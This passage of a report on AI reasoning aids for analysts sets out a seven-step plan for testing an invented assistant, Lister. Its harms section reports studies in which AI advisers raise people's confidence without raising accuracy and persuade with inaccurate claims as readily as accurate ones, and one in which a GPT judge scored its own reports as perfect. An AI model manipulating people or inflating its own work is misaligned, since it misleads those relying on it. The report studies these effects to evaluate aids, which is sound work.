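The model can propose a piece of evidence or an objection, but the proposal doesn't enter the argument until the person accepts it. When she compares rival claims, the system draws up a matrix based on ACH, with the most diagnostic evidence at the top. She can override the model's ratings or exclude a piece of evidence to see whether a claim holds up without it. The system flags any of the model's earlier summaries that a change makes out of date.

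The designers illustrate the system with three invented scenarios. In one, a researcher wants to know whether a redesigned cancer drug helps patients. The system finds 16 pieces of evidence for the claim and four against it. When she colours the evidence by source, she sees that 12 of the 16 supporting pieces come from studies of mice. The only supporting piece from a trial in patients describes why the drug should work, and that trial found no benefit. The claim depends on an assumption that none of the papers states, that what works in mice will work in people, so she narrows her claim to mice.

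In the intelligence scenario, an analyst compares opposite claims about whether the United States can close its shortage of rare-earth magnets within five years. Most of the evidence describes the shortage, which both sides accept, so hardly any of it favors one claim over the other. The useful result is a list of milestones to watch, such as new factories starting operation.

These scenarios show how the record could help, but the designers wrote them. The designers also asked four professionals for feedback in sessions of about an hour each: a data analyst at a consultancy, a business executive, a lawyer and an immunologist. None was an intelligence analyst. The professionals watched a guided demonstration and compared it with their own work. All of them recognised the parts of an argument, but they built arguments in different orders. The lawyer starts with a claim, while the data analyst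 collects pieces of information until they form an overall view. This fits the idea behind TRACE that software should support reasoning without imposing a sequence.

The executive wanted AI to do "a lot of remembering, but not a lot of thinking". The consultant comes to understand documents by sorting through them, and worried that having a system lay out the argument in advance might save time but weaken that understanding. A designer could respond by having analysts sketch their own argument first. The professionals also pointed out that the role of a piece of evidence is a poor guide to how much weight it deserves. A lawyer would give a Supreme Court ruling more weight than a lower court's, even if both supported the same claim.

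Vink and colleagues did not compare GroundWork with a chatbot or a blank page, so nobody knows yet whether people reason better with it. Requiring a person to accept each proposal is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. An analyst with a deadline may accept 50 proposals in a row without checking them, and reviewing proposals won't show her evidence that the model missed.

A record can include numbers as well. In Analytica, the model splits a claim into a tree of smaller claims and checks the ones at the ends, using web searches or its own data analysis. It gives each a score between 0 and 1, then combines the scores as a weighted sum. Suppose the claim is that Saddam has hidden stockpiles, and the model produces this:

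$$0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.63$$

Here "Iraq kept some of the chemical weapons it made" scores 0.8, and "Iraq could hide them from inspectors" scores 0.7. If an analyst doubts the first claim, she can lower its score to 0.3, and the total falls to 0.43. She can see at once how much her conclusion depends on that claim, which she would not see from a page of prose.

The weighted sum has a serious flaw for questions like this one. If Iraq kept none of its weapons, the first score is 0 and Saddam cannot have hidden stockpiles of them. The formula still gives $0.1 + 0 + 0.21 = 0.31$, because it adds the two claims separately even though the first is a necessary condition. Cheng and colleagues also tried a version that joins claims with "and" and "or", which could express this condition, but they prefer the weighted sum because it is less sensitive to random errors in the scores.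 On 736 forecasting problems in economics, finance and politics, their best version was right about 71% of the time. That is good evidence for using it in forecasting, but not much evidence of how well the tree captures an argument over someone's motives.

In *Analytic Abduction*, Pareschi (2026) proposes a record for cases where the evidence doesn't yet justify choosing one explanation. It lists the remaining explanations, how they compete, why none can be chosen yet, and what would decide between them. The system commits to an explanation only when that explanation's score passes a threshold people set in advance. Such a record could counteract the narrowing that Zhong and colleagues observed, because the aid would have to keep rival hypotheses until something ruled them out.

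The threshold should depend on what the two possible mistakes would cost. If acting on a false explanation costs $L$ and failing to act on a true one costs $M$, acting is better when the probability $p$ satisfies

$$p > \frac{L}{L+M}.$$

Pareschi recommends a high threshold where acting wrongly does far more harm than investigating further. If starting a war over weapons that don't exist is nine times as bad as leaving real ones alone, officials should be more than 90% sure the weapons exist before going to war. But in the earlier example of mobilising against a surprise attack, the threshold would be only 5%, and an aid that required near certainty would be dangerous.

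A formula like this also requires real probabilities. Pareschi calculates scores partly from how close an explanation's text is in meaning to the text of the observations. "Saddam obstructs the inspectors" is probably closer to "Saddam is hiding weapons" than to "Saddam wants to look dangerous to Iran", yet both explanations predict the obstruction. Experts can adjust how the explanations interact, but the aid would still need another way to judge how likely the evidence is under each explanation. The paper illustrates the method with an epidemic and a cyberattack, but doesn't test whether people decide better with it.

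## Testing an AI judgment aid before relying on it

Designers have built and demonstrated several of these aids without testing whether people judge better with them, so an agency that wants to rely on one will have to test that itself. Suppose a government department is considering Lister, an invented assistant for policy analysts. An analyst gives Lister her draft and sources, and it lists explanations she hasn't considered and evidence that ought to exist but isn't in her file. The department could test it in seven steps.

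### Step 1: Decide what should improve

The claim that Lister "improves analysis" is too vague for any result to disprove. A testable claim would be that analysts who use Lister cover more of the plausible explanations and ask for more useful evidence, without becoming worse at judging which explanation is most likely. The last condition is needed because analysts in the 2018 ACH trial got much better at rating evidence but no better at reaching conclusions.

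The department should also write down what would count as failure. For example, it could reject Lister if the gain over cheaper alternatives is smaller than $d = 0.4$, or if analysts' probabilities become noticeably less accurate. It has to do this before seeing any results, because a useless aid will often look good on at least one measure. If researchers try seven independent measures, and each has a 5% chance of showing a difference by luck, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.95^7$, or about 30%.

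Researchers call this preregistration, and it also stops them from quietly dropping failed predictions. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) registered the prediction that an AI adviser would persuade people more easily of true answers than of false ones. In their first experiment, the adviser persuaded people of true answers 76% of the time and of false ones 82% of the time. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the result didn't support their prediction, and they reported that.

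### Step 2: Choose comparison groups

The department draws lots to divide its analysts into four groups, which all work on the same cases. One group uses Lister.

| Comparison group | What its members have | What it rules out if Lister's users do better |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | Their usual tools, without AI | They would have done as well anyway |
| Same model, no technique | An ordinary chatbot built on the model that Lister uses | Any access to the model would have helped as much |
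| Blank template | A form with spaces for other explanations and missing evidence, and as much time as Lister's users take | A reminder and extra time would have helped as much |

Suppose a case has six plausible explanations. On average, unaided analysts cover 2.0 of them, analysts with a paper template 2.8, analysts with a chatbot 2.9 and analysts with Lister 3.1. A department that compared Lister only with unaided analysts would credit it with 1.1 extra explanations. But the template alone adds 0.8, and a chatbot that the department may already have adds 0.9.

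The groups also have to stay different. Most of the control group in the 2018 trial drew up their own matrices, and an unaided analyst today may open a chatbot out of habit. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, told participants they would exclude anyone who used web search or AI tools. A department can go further and block both on the computers used for the trial.

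It is also worth having raters assess the lists Lister produces without an analyst, which requires no extra participants. If these lists are as good as the ones analysts produce with Lister's help, the analysts are adding nothing to this part of the work.

### Step 3: Choose the cases

Invented cases give the cleanest measurements, because researchers can calculate the right answer and decide what to leave out. In one such case, school enrolment in a district has fallen by a fifth. Families may have moved away, new fees may be keeping children at home, or officials may have changed how they count. Given the information in the file, there is a 30% chance that families moved away. The researchers have left out the enrolment figures for neighbouring districts, which would have had an 80% chance of rising if families had moved and a 10% chance if they hadn't.

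An analyst who asks for those figures and finds a rise can revise her 30% to

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.1} \approx 77\%.$$

If she finds no rise, she can lower it to about 9%. Either result improves her estimate, and her expected Brier score for that explanation falls from 0.21 to 0.11. Researchers can calculate this improvement for every item they have withheld, so they can score analysts on how useful their requests are. This is much better than counting requests, because anyone can raise the count by asking for 30 documents, whether or not they are useful.

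The drawback is that real files are longer and messier, and nobody supplies the percentages. Past events with the outcome removed are more realistic. HypoArena uses such cases, but Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the cases do not recreate exactly what people knew at the time. An investigator who knows that a valve caused an explosion will describe the valve more carefully than the door handles, and removing her conclusion leaves those details in place. The experts who checked a sample of the cases saw only ones from biomedicine, finance and social science, and none of the accident reports. A department that still has the original file, with a date on every document, should use that instead.

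A worse problem is that the model's training data may include the outcome. Suppose the department asks why a certain bank failed in 2023. It can remove the cause from the file, but the model may have been trained on hundreds of articles about the failure. Lister would list the true cause and impress the raters, but the department would learn nothing about how Lister would perform on a bank that fails next year. The chatbot group would have the same advantage, so comparing it with the Lister group might still be fair. But the unaided analysts and the template users would look worse than they really are.

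The safest cases are events that happened after the model's training data ended, or ones that the department never made public. Changing names, places and dates may help with older events. Researchers can check whether the disguise works by giving the model the file several times and asking it to identify the event. They also have to restrict any web search to material from before the outcome. They can then compare results on old and new cases. If Lister lists the true cause in 80% of cases from before the end of its training data and in 45% of later ones, the 45% is probably the better guide to its future work, provided the later cases are about as hard.

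People can remember outcomes too. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) describes a test in which 15 practitioners each looked at 50 company experiments, each comparing two versions of a web page, and guessed which version had won. The researchers excluded anyone who had studied the published collection of these experiments, as well as any answer where the participant recognised the case.

Neither people nor models can remember the answer to a live question, but the answer may never come. Artner and colleagues suggest looking for puzzles that later events happen to solve, such as the properties of a secret weapon that a country eventually uses in battle. They also warn that scoring accuracy can reward analysts for making easy calls, which is another reason to give every group the same questions. For Lister, it would make sense to measure mostly on invented cases, then use a few recent and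 live ones to check that the results hold up on realistic material.

### Step 4: Choose measures and blind the raters

Invented cases can largely be scored without raters. For other cases, asking raters to choose between answers works better than asking them to mark each one. When Zhong and colleagues used an AI judge to score 15 models' hypotheses on a five-point scale, the models' averages were all within a point of each other, but direct comparisons separated the models clearly.

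Raters should not know which group wrote a report. Marcoci and colleagues hid each team's size and working method from their raters. Blinding is harder with Lister because its users' reports may all contain a section called "Missing evidence". The researchers should put every report into the same format, then ask the raters to guess which group each came from. With four equal groups, random guesses would be right about 25% of the time, so if raters are right 60% of the time, they aren't blind.

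If 400 analysts write two reports each, and three human raters each spend 15 minutes on every report, the rating takes 600 hours. A language model could rate the reports in an afternoon, so the department will want to know whether it can trust the model's ratings.

The evidence on agreement between AI raters and people is mixed. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) compared an AI's judgments of arguments on one topic with those of 288 people recruited online. The AI agreed with the majority 72% of the time, while two people agreed with each other only 56% of the time. That comparison favors the AI, because a majority is less erratic than any one person. A fairer test compared the AI with one person at a time on how well each matched everyone else, and the AI did at least as well in 84% of comparisons. Even this result is only weak evidence that the AI judges arguments well, because the people barely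 agreed with one another.

Comparing an AI judge with legal experts is a harder test. *AppellateGen* (2026) found correlations of 0.45 to 0.77 between an AI judge's scores for the quality of AI-written appeal judgments and the scores of four legal experts. But *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), which used cases from the European Court of Human Rights, found correlations of only 0.16 to 0.33 between three AI judges' scores and the average human score. These correlations may have been low partly because nearly all the human scores were high, which left little variation to match. The three AI judges gave different scores but ranked the systems similarly, so they may be more useful for deciding which report is better than for deciding whether a report is good.

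*Towards Automated Situation Awareness* (2025), the example closest to Lister's work, supports the same conclusion. It had a GPT model judge AI-written reports for peacebuilders. The model gave its own reports an average of 100% and a rival model's 93%. Two human experts gave them 62% and 64% for relevance and completeness. The experts also preferred the GPT reports in 76% of direct comparisons, so the model may have ranked the two sets correctly, but anyone who saw only its scores would have thought its own reports were perfect.

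AI raters can also be biased toward formatted answers, and that bias alone could decide the trial. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with headings, bullet points and similar formatting. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the five models chose the formatted answer between 73% and 97% of the time, compared with 57% for two human annotators. If Lister's users paste in its lists while unaided analysts write paragraphs, an AI rater could rate the Lister group's work higher for its formatting, regardless of the quality of the analysis.

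Bias towards longer answers is harder to establish. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that AI judges ranked answers to one set of medical questions about 1.3 places higher for each doubling in length. This could be fair, since longer answers may contain more useful information. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) offers better evidence of bias. When people considered two answers equally good but the AI judge preferred one, the judge chose the longer answer 69% of the time. The preference also depends on the model. When Soumik tested padded answers, three models favoured the longer version, one was neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter one.

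Soumik also tested remedies, and the best combined explicit criteria, step-by-step reasoning and judging each pair in both orders. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human preferences from about 58% to 69.5%. One independent researcher did this work on models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may behave differently. A department can run a quick check on its own AI raters by showing them the same report twice, once as plain text and once with headings.

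For the Lister trial, AI raters should see reports of similar length without formatting, and judge every pair in both orders. These raters should be models from companies other than the one that makes Lister. Human experts should rate a random sample of perhaps 100 pairs. If the AI raters agree with the experts about as often as the experts agree with one another, the department can use AI ratings for the rest.

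### Step 5: Set the sample size

A trial that is too small will usually miss a real benefit. The usual aim is 80% power, which means an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is as large as expected. With $n$ people in each group, the standard error of an effect size is about $\sqrt{2/n}$. A result is significant when it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that, or 2.80 in all. So

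$$d = 2.80\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad n = \frac{2 \times 2.80^2}{d^2} = \frac{15.7}{d^2}.$$

For $d = 0.4$, this comes to about 98 people per group.

| People per group | Smallest effect detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|
| 25 | 0.79 |
| 50 | 0.56 |
| 98 | 0.40 |
| 392 | 0.20 |

The 2018 ACH trial had 25 analysts in each group, so it could reliably detect only an effect size of about 0.8 or more, which is very large for this kind of research. If Lister's true effect size is 0.4, a trial of that size has only about a 29% chance of detecting it. Any significant result would also exaggerate the true effect by more than a third, because with 25 people per group the measured effect size has to be at least 0.55 to be significant.

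Four groups of 98 require 392 analysts, which is more than most departments have. The department could drop the unaided group, since the chatbot and the template are the more serious alternatives, or recruit from other departments. It could also have everyone do a case without help beforehand. If scores on that case correlate with later scores at 0.6, adjusting for them removes 36% of the unexplained variation, and each group needs 63 people instead of 98.

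The department will need more people than these figures suggest if analysts work in teams, because their results will depend on one another, or if it wants to know who benefits. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compared one-sided AI advice with debates and group discussion. The study based its sample size on its most demanding question, whether the effect of each format depended on people's earlier beliefs. The department might ask whether Lister helps new analysts more than experienced ones. It would then estimate each group's benefit from only half the sample, and the difference between the two would carry the uncertainty of both estimates. Detecting a difference of 0.4 between the two benefits takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall benefit of 0.4.

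### Step 6: Look for harm

Lister could increase the number of explanations in each report while reducing the number of different explanations across the department. Suppose unaided analysts each list two or three explanations, and the group lists 20 different ones in total. Analysts using Lister each list five, but mostly the same five, so the group's total falls to six or seven. Every report looks more thorough, even though the group has considered fewer possibilities. The researchers should therefore count the distinct explanations across each group as well as the average per report.

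Lister may also make analysts more confident without making them more accurate. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, a chatbot argued against each participant's answer to a difficult question. Average confidence rose from 21% to 76%, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%. The chatbot was right about half the time, so it was unlikely to improve accuracy much, and it gave participants no good reason to become so confident. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that access to AI advice lowered the share of correct answers by about 18 percentage points in one experiment, even as people became more confident and said "I don't know" less often. Raising the stakes reduced the increase in confidence by less than a quarter and did not noticeably change accuracy.

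To test for loss of skill, the department can give everyone a new case to do without Lister after three months. If Lister's users find fewer explanations than colleagues who never had it, they have probably stopped looking on their own. This would matter most when Lister is unavailable or has missed something.

The hardest harm to detect is an aid persuading people without improving their judgment. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint first released in June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people try to change opinions about British policy. The people included champion debaters, who had weeks to prepare and could win cash prizes. The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. In another experiment, AI persuaded people to give about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to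 charity than a control group gave, while professional fundraisers increased giving by about 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but when the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and did no better than the debaters. Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and people whose partner made more false claims were hardly more likely to feel lied to. Most of the effect faded within five to ten months, but an analyst may send her report the same afternoon, before it fades.

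These experiments concerned matters of opinion, so they can't show whether people ended up with better views. The department would have the same problem if it asked only whether analysts changed their minds after reading Lister's list. It needs cases with known answers and an aid that sometimes argues for a wrong one.

Liu and colleagues did this with a quiz. For each question, they told an AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to argue for either the right or the wrong answer, chosen at random. The table shows their results alongside those of two invented aids.

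| | Correct without the aid | Correct when it argues for the right answer | Correct when it argues for the wrong answer | Average with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70% | 82% | 55% | 69% |
| An aid that only persuades | 60% | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| An aid that improves judgment | 60% | 80% | 60% | 70% |

Since the aid argues for the wrong answer half the time, its choice of side contains no information. People can do better on average only by using its arguments to work out which answer is right. The AI's choice of side moved the quiz takers' accuracy by 27 percentage points, but their gains when it argued for the right answer and their losses when it argued for the wrong one roughly cancelled out, so on average they did about as well as people who had no help. They could still partly tell when the AI was wrong, since they chose its answer 89% of the time when it was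 right and 46% when it was wrong.

If people respond to an aid in this way, the same figures imply that their accuracy is $55.1 + 27.3a$ percent when the aid is right a fraction $a$ of the time. This is above the unaided 70.2% only when $a$ exceeds about 55%. An aid that is right 90% of the time would bring them to about 80%, which is a useful gain but less than the 90% they would get by always copying it.

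To adapt this design to Lister, the researchers rig its lists in a random half of the invented cases. They put a wrong explanation at the top, give it the most convincing support, and leave out the true one. They should tell analysts beforehand that the tool may mislead them in some cases, and afterwards which cases those were. A long list may also be persuasive simply because it is long, so a version that offers only three suggestions would be worth testing.

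Analysts can ignore good advice as well as follow bad advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) covers ten sets of decisions in which the AI was right 77% of the time, and finds that people seldom changed their minds when correct advice contradicted them. Decisions were more accurate when a person and the AI decided separately and a second person settled disagreements than when people were given the AI's advice. The department should therefore report results separately for cases in which Lister was right and cases in which it was wrong, because an average could hide both kinds of mistake.

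Policy analysts usually work without being told the correct answer afterwards, so the department shouldn't skip testing and expect them to learn from experience if Lister is unreliable. Jones and colleagues tested something similar, with advisers that were always right or always wrong. When participants were told the correct answer after each question, they followed the good adviser 67% of the time and the bad one 21%. Without that feedback, they followed the good adviser 38% of the time and the bad one 48%. The participants in the first two experiments were students answering puzzles, and professionals may be warier.

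### Step 7: Run a field trial and keep monitoring

An aid can succeed in a trial and still be useless in the office. For example, Lister might help analysts find two more explanations that their editors were already adding. Artner and colleagues note that most experiments on structured techniques have tested individuals, although agencies use the techniques partly to help groups work together. A field trial tests the aid under the office's usual conditions, including its editors, deadlines and meetings.

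The department could randomly choose half its teams to use Lister for six months, and give it to the others afterwards. Choosing whole teams makes it less likely that an analyst with Lister will share its suggestions with a colleague without it. Raters who don't know which teams had Lister then compare a random sample of the real reports. Artner and colleagues also recommend asking for the opinions of the officials who read the reports, and especially of the people who brief them, because briefers understand both the analysis and what the officials want from it. The department can't tell from these opinions whether the reports are right, but it may learn that nobody reads the list of alternatives.

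The department should also log every suggestion Lister makes and what the analyst did with it. It can then check whether the missing evidence turned up when somebody looked for it, and whether that evidence changed the report.

The department has to keep monitoring the aid after the trial, because the earlier results may no longer apply when the company behind the model releases a new version. It can keep 50 cases that it never publishes and rerun them after every update. It can also track how often analysts accept suggestions, but a rise from 40% to 90% could mean either that the suggestions have improved or that analysts have stopped reading them.

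An audit can tell these apart. Each month someone checks 60 randomly chosen suggestions that analysts accepted. If 5% of accepted suggestions were unsupported, the chance of finding none in 60 would be $0.95^{60}$, or about 5%. A clean audit is therefore fairly good evidence that the rate is below 5%. The department should decide in advance how many unsupported suggestions would lead it to switch Lister off, because by the time an audit finds them, people will have grown used to having it.

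### Can anyone score wisdom?

A sceptic could accept all seven steps and still deny that they measure wisdom. When a question has no known answer, raters set the score, so a high score shows only that they approve. The most valuable advice is what every expert has overlooked, and those experts will probably mark it down. If an aid had told a panel of weapons specialists in 2002 that Saddam had disarmed and couldn't prove it, they might well have called this naive. A developer who keeps adjusting an aid to raise its score will also teach it to give raters what they already like.

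Some evidence supports the sceptic's view, and suggests that expert approval can be a very poor guide to whether a judgment is correct, even when the experts agree. The practitioners who guessed the results of web page experiments were right 48.5% of the time. A majority vote among all 15 was right on 24 out of 50, and even their confident answers were no better than chance. In the study of human rights cases, the quality of a model's reasoning was almost unrelated to whether it predicted the court's decision.

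This is a good argument against calling an aid wise just because it scored well, but a much weaker one against testing. The department is checking narrower claims, and some of them don't depend on anybody's taste. The enrolment figures from neighbouring districts are useful whatever the raters think of them. An aid that leads analysts to the wrong answer on a case with a known solution has done harm, and it would be odd to trust it with harder questions. The researchers also needed scoring to discover that the 15 practitioners, who were qualified and had years of experience, were guessing.

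The sceptic's best point is that everyone may reject a good idea. The field trial can partly address this because its log includes the suggestions that analysts and raters dismissed. Someone can review them a year or two later, when more evidence is available on at least some of the questions. If a fair number of the rejected explanations turn out to be right, the department should start to doubt its raters.
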